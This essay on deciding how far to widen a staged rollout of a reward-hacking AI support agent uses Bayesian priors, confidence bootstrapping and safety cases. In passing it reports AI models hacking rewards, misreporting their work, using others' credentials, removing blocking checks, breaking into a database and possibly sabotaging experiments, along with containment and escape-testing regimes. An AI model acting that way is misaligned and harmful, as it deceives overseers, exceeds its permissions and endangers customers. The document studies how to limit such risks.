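The support company's 10,000-ticket canary has finished without a recorded hack, and the company has to choose how many tickets the next stage will contain. To choose, it wants to know how likely the next stage is to go wrong. It can't calculate this from the upper bound of 3 hacks in 10,000 alone, because the bound only shows which hack rates would make a clean canary surprising. It needs a *prior*, a statement of how probable it thought each hack rate was before the canary began.

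### A tenfold widening

The simplest choice is a *uniform prior*, which treats every hack rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tickets, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is almost the same as Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts with no opinion, so an equally long clean run is again an even bet. After the canary, the chance that a pilot of 100,000 tickets is clean is only 9%. A company that goes from the canary straight to the pilot and expects no hacks is making a bet it would lose ten times out of eleven.

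The uniform prior is too pessimistic. It gives an even chance that the agent hacks on more than half of all tickets, and only one chance in 20,000 that it hacks less than once in 20,000. No company would deploy an agent to customers if it believed that. But choosing a more optimistic prior is also risky. When the data contain no hacks, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape at very low rates, where the company knows least. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen because it looks plausible or simplifies the algebra can introduce unjustified assumptions.

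### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced earlier as a way to handle missing detail about failures, requires the company to specify much less. In its simplest form, the company specifies only the probability P that the agent's hack rate is exactly zero. The method then spreads the remaining 1 − P over the other rates in whatever way makes the next stage look worst.

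For this question, the worst arrangement puts all of the remaining probability on a single rate q. The chance that the next m tickets are clean is then

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The denominator is the chance of the clean run the company has already seen, and the numerator is the chance of that run followed by m more clean tickets. The company tries every q and keeps the lowest R.

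R is lowest at an intermediate q. An agent that hacks very often would almost certainly have hacked during the canary, and one that hacks extremely rarely probably won't hack in the next stage either. With P at 0.9 and 10,000 clean tickets, the worst agent for a next stage the same size as the canary hacks about once in 14,000 tickets, and R is 0.974. For a next stage nine times as large as the canary, the worst agent hacks about once in 38,000 tickets, and R is 0.929.

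| Prior | Next 10,000 clean | Next 90,000 clean | Next 1,000,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| P = 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| P = 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.9% | 90.5% |
| P = 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

These figures look far better than the uniform prior's mostly because of P. With a P of 0.9 and no canary, the company could already have claimed a 90% chance that any stage would be clean. The canary cuts the risk from 10% to 2.6% for the next 10,000 tickets, but only to 9.5% for a month at full scale.

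The company has to redo the search for q whenever the question changes. If it reused the one-in-14,000 agent from the smaller stage for the larger one, it would get 94.9% instead of 92.9%. Reusing a worst case in this way is an easy mistake, and Zhao and colleagues show that it always makes the answer too optimistic.

Imperfect monitoring also weakens the result. If the monitoring catches one hack in ten, the canary counts as about 1,000 tickets, so the next 10,000 are effectively a tenfold widening, and R falls from 97.4% to 92.7%. If the company doesn't know how sensitive its monitoring is, R returns to 90%.

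The same approach can support a claim about the hack rate. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death by the classical method. Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. For the support company, showing that the agent hacks less than once in 20,000 tickets would take about 15,000 clean tickets with the 90% prior, 60,000 by the classical rule of three, and 104,000 with the 10% prior.

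### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this calculation into a rollout schedule. The developer states P and decides how confident it wants to be that the next stage will go without a mishap. These two numbers determine a multiplier, k. The next stage may be up to k times as large as all the mishap-free exposure so far. If that stage is also free of mishaps, the developer adds it to the total and calculates the limit for the following stage. Bishop et al. call this process *confidence bootstrapping*.

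For 95% confidence in the next stage, their figures give the following limits, which the last column converts into tickets for the support company:

| Prior probability of no fault | Multiplier k | Largest next stage after the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 0.93 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The limit is very sensitive to the prior near the bottom of the table. Raising the prior from 0.92 to 0.93 doubles the permitted stage size, and at 0.95 the developer hardly needs a canary. I doubt that anyone can distinguish 92% from 93% confidence in an AI model, so a developer would be wise to calculate the stage size for a range of priors and see how much it changes.

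Bishop and colleagues give an example with self-driving cars. The developer is 80% confident that its cars have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, which is close enough to zero for a short test. It wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without an accident, so k is 3. One car drives for a month, then three cars drive for a month, bringing the total to four car-months. This would allow twelve more, but the developer runs nine cars for the next month, bringing the total to 13. It may then run the nine cars for 39 more car-months, or about 4.3 months each.

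With a prior of 0.92, the support company could follow its canary with a stage of 50,000 tickets, then 300,000, and then a full month. With a prior of 0.5, it would need about 35 stages between the canary and a full month.

The faster schedule works quite well against the agent in the running example, even though the company's 92% confidence in the agent is misplaced. At one hack in 20,000 tickets, the agent has only a 5% chance of getting through both the canary and the 50,000-ticket stage cleanly, and practically no chance of getting through the 300,000-ticket stage. These odds assume that the monitoring can detect the discouraging message. If it can't, the agent passes every stage, and the company uses each pass to justify a larger one.

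Steady growth uses up the permitted exposure sooner than people may expect. Suppose k is 5 and the pilot has run cleanly for six months. If the company keeps the same firms, the evidence covers the next 30 months. If it has been adding ten firms a month and keeps doing so, the evidence covers less than nine months, because later months contain more tickets. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles work in a restricted site such as a mine for two years, and the operator then adds ten vehicles a month. The period it can be confident about shrinks to about ten months. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period stays above 15 months.

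The method works only if every task carries the same chance of a mishap, independently of the others, and neither the system nor the mix of tasks changes. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions could hold for vehicles with simple, fixed jobs. For cars sold to the public, they expect the method to work only for short periods between updates. A single mishap also ends the calculation, since it proves that the rate was never zero. The company then has to work out how much of the earlier evidence still applies after the repair.

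A hack rate of exactly zero isn't believable for a language model. Bishop and colleagues allow for a small rate, so the company might say it is 90% confident that the agent hacks less than once in ten million tickets. The company's confidence in a clean run then barely changes for the next 90,000 tickets, becoming 92%, but falls from 90.5% to 82% for a month at full scale. Over five years and 60 million tickets, an agent that only just met the claim would average six hacks, so no number of clean tickets could turn this prior into confidence that the agent will never hack.

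### The objection to bootstrapping on exposure

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argues in his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* that using clean testing alone to justify more testing in this way puts other road users at undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that start from the claim that a system is "probably perfect", and to phased releases of updates.

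A later paper by the inventors of confidence bootstrapping shows why the early stages are a problem. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a developer who claims that a system fails with probability at most q_L per use. The claim is true with probability p_L. If it is false, the failure probability could be as high as q_H. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

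p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H.

In their example, the developer is 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in a billion, and if the developer is wrong, the rate is at most one in 1,000. The formula gives about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that total comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false, so lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion, with the same 99% confidence, would leave the total almost unchanged.

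The first people to encounter the system therefore bear a risk that depends mainly on how often developers are wrong about their own systems. Each clean stage lowers that risk for whoever comes next. Neither the pedestrians near a test car nor the customers of the twenty pilot firms have agreed to bear it. Bishop and colleagues would answer that some operation has to come first, and that calculating the risk at least lets somebody decide whether it is acceptable. I think Koopman is right about exposure alone, and the table of priors supports him, because a clean canary does so little to justify a stage a hundred times its size.

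Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the *safety case* instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The support company would widen the rollout when it had a good argument that the agent would behave well at the next size. The clean canary would be one piece of evidence, but the argument would also have to cover, for example, whether the next firms send tickets that the canary didn't contain.

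Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers will have to release cars before they can be highly confident that the cars are safe enough. In return, they ask for as much testing and simulation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, monitoring after release that leads to prompt fixes, and a strong safety culture. In their proposal, developers must judge that the car is safe enough to run at a given scale before starting even a small pilot, and may not set a low standard at launch on the grounds that updates will fix the problems.

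They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a developer that records 100 million miles of driving. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. If there are 50 such kinds of event, about 18 will be absent, and together those 18 will happen about once every 5.4 million miles. Reward hacks could add up in the same way, even if each kind is too rare to appear in a pilot.

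The monitoring in Positive Trust Balance covers near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are usually more common, so a developer can learn from them before anyone is hurt. For the support company, a near miss might be a discouraging message that a filter stopped, or a case where a customer wrote "never mind" and a support manager called them back. Counting these would help with hacks somebody has already thought of.

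Koopman's own objection still applies under Positive Trust Balance, because the public is exposed while the developer learns. But the developer can't treat that exposure as the whole argument. Positive Trust Balance gives no formula for the size of the next stage, so a company that adopts it might still use confidence bootstrapping to set an upper limit.

### Where the prior could come from

For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor look at similar systems that passed similar checks and find the share that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor then lowers that share somewhat, because the data may be unreliable.

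AI developers have a short record. Of the four ChatGPT releases in OpenAI's deployment simulation study, one brought a new kind of reward hack, calculator hacking. A uniform prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives the next release a (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, chance of bringing none. At that probability, a company that wants 95% confidence would have to keep the next stage smaller than half the canary. Even that limit is generous, because the study could not be expected to notice new kinds of misbehaviour rarer than about one in 35,000, so a release recorded as having no new hack could still have several rare ones.

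Reward-trained models can also be expected to do worse than ordinary software, because programmers introduce faults by accident, while reinforcement learning searches for any loophole in the scoring procedure. The prior should therefore depend heavily on what the training rewarded. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend avoiding rewards for hacks, cleaning up training tasks with both AI agents and human reviewers, and penalising models that exploit their test environments. The support company could search its training logs for tickets that were closed with the problem unsolved. If it found that the discouraging message had received a high score in those cases, it could not justify a prior of 0.9.

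A deliberate search for bad behaviour can raise the prior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes auditor agents that use a lot of computing power to repeatedly change a model's tasks and surroundings and watch how it reacts. OpenAI uses them partly because some serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary traffic or too damaging to wait for. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data.

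The more likely an audit is to find a hack if there is one, the more the prior rises when the audit finds nothing. Suppose the company starts with a 50% prior that the proxy holds. If the audit would find an existing hack 80% of the time, finding nothing raises the prior to 83%. To raise it to 90%, the audit would have to find an existing hack 89% of the time. The company could estimate this rate by training a few agents to hack in known ways and seeing how many the auditors catch, although planted hacks may be easier to find than real ones.

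Evidence from tests also has to carry over to real use. OpenAI reports that models that often reasoned about being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so tests can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI also cautions that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so a company can't simply reuse its prior from an older agent.

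Priors may be easiest to defend for the parts around the model, such as the ordinary code that protects tickets about medical alarms. An engineer might be 99% sure that ten lines of code are correct, but I can't think of evidence that would justify 99% confidence that a reward-trained agent never discourages a customer.

### Sizing a stage by expected harm

So far a mild hack and a disastrous one have counted the same. The expected harm from a kind of hack is its rate times the number of tickets times the harm each instance does. Here are two kinds, with invented figures:

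| | Mild hack | Severe hack |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 tickets | 1 in 10 million tickets |
| Harm per hack | $20 | $5 million |
| Average number in a 100,000-ticket pilot | 100 | 0.01 |
| Expected harm per month at full scale | $20,000 | $500,000 |

The severe hack does 25 times as much expected harm as the mild one, but there is a 99% chance that it never occurs during the pilot. The company will probably spend the weeks after the pilot fixing the mild hack.

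In practice, the company doesn't know the severe hack's rate. Conservative Bayesian inference can put an upper bound on its expected rate after n clean tickets. If the company was 90% sure beforehand that the agent has no severe hack, the bound is about 0.039/n. After a clean pilot, that is 0.39 severe hacks per million tickets, so the expected harm is at most $1.97 per ticket.

Suppose the new agent saves $1 per ticket compared with the old one. Full release isn't yet justified on these figures, because the expected harm of $1.97 per ticket exceeds the saving. It becomes justified after about 197,000 clean tickets in total. Until then, the company accepts some expected harm at each stage in order to learn more, and it can set a limit on that harm. If the limit is $100,000 per stage, the stage after the pilot may contain about 51,000 tickets. If that stage is clean, the next may contain about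 77,000, which would bring the total past 197,000.

The result again depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 99%, the company would need about 19,000 clean tickets for full release, and with a prior of 50% it would need 1.4 million. Reducing the harm per hack can help more than raising the prior or collecting more clean tickets. If a limit in ordinary code caps the cost of the worst hack at $5,000 instead of $5 million, the expected harm after the canary alone is about two cents per ticket.

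Averages are a poor guide when the company couldn't recover from a single hack. A firm with $3 million in the bank won't survive a $5 million claim, however favourable the average was, and money can't bring back a customer who died because an alarm line was down. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly lists harm that is instantaneous or irremediable among its criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. The company should plan the next stage as though such a hack will happen, even after a clean run, and widen the rollout only if it could stop or contain the damage.

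The same caution applies when even a small stage could do a lot of damage. The cost of a refund hack grows with the number of tickets, but an agent that can reach other companies' computers could do the most damage on its first ticket. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's database had no public users. Transformer points out that a model used only inside an AI company could also sabotage the code for experiments or hide inconvenient results. Limiting the number of users does little to prevent such harm, so the developer has to limit what the model can reach.

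Caution is also warranted when harm is slow to appear, because a company that widens the rollout every month could reach full scale before it sees the first cancellations. It can either wait longer between stages or keep them small enough that it could bear the harm it has caused but can't yet see.

A company can widen a rollout by adding tickets or by adding permissions, and it makes sense to do one at a time. If the agent starts handling ten times as many tickets in the same month that its refund limit rises from $50 to $5,000, the company will get its first evidence about large refunds while operating at ten times the scale.

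### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI defines its stages mainly by what a model can reach. In its November 2026 account of how it manages frontier risk, it distinguishes research, where models run in sealed-off environments, from internal deployment to employees and external deployment to everyone else. The safety review before each step covers both the model and the safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

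OpenAI changes its safeguards as a model moves from training to internal deployment. During training, it assumes that it can't rely on the model's good behaviour, so it depends more on containment and monitoring. It has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the containment. Internal deployment is a large step even though all the users are employees. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that employees can give a model access to more of the internet, to Slack, to code and to internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

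This is closer to Koopman's proposal than to confidence bootstrapping. The review assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, which can't be determined by counting clean tasks. It also considers severity. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An expected-harm calculation needs both estimates, though the probability of a failure that has never happened will be hard to estimate.

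OpenAI also wants safety cases before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and any one could veto the run. The veto power protects against one manager's overconfidence, but less so if they all rely on the same monitoring. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only training, so they don't set a standard for widening a deployment.

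By August 2026, OpenAI had used small stages to decide on a large one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The hold followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that the upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI could see that the possible harm had grown without knowing how often the model would misbehave.

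The bootstrapping formula would be a poor guide to that decision. A larger training run produces a different model, so small runs without incidents don't count as exposure for it. They are better evidence about the safeguards than about the larger model, provided that model isn't much better at getting around them.

The reviews can stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it tended to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Because the reviews sometimes block a release, their approval is stronger evidence. But these faults were common enough for OpenAI's tests to measure an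 increase. The support agent's discouraging message appeared in only one ticket in 20,000, so it would probably not have changed any of the scores.
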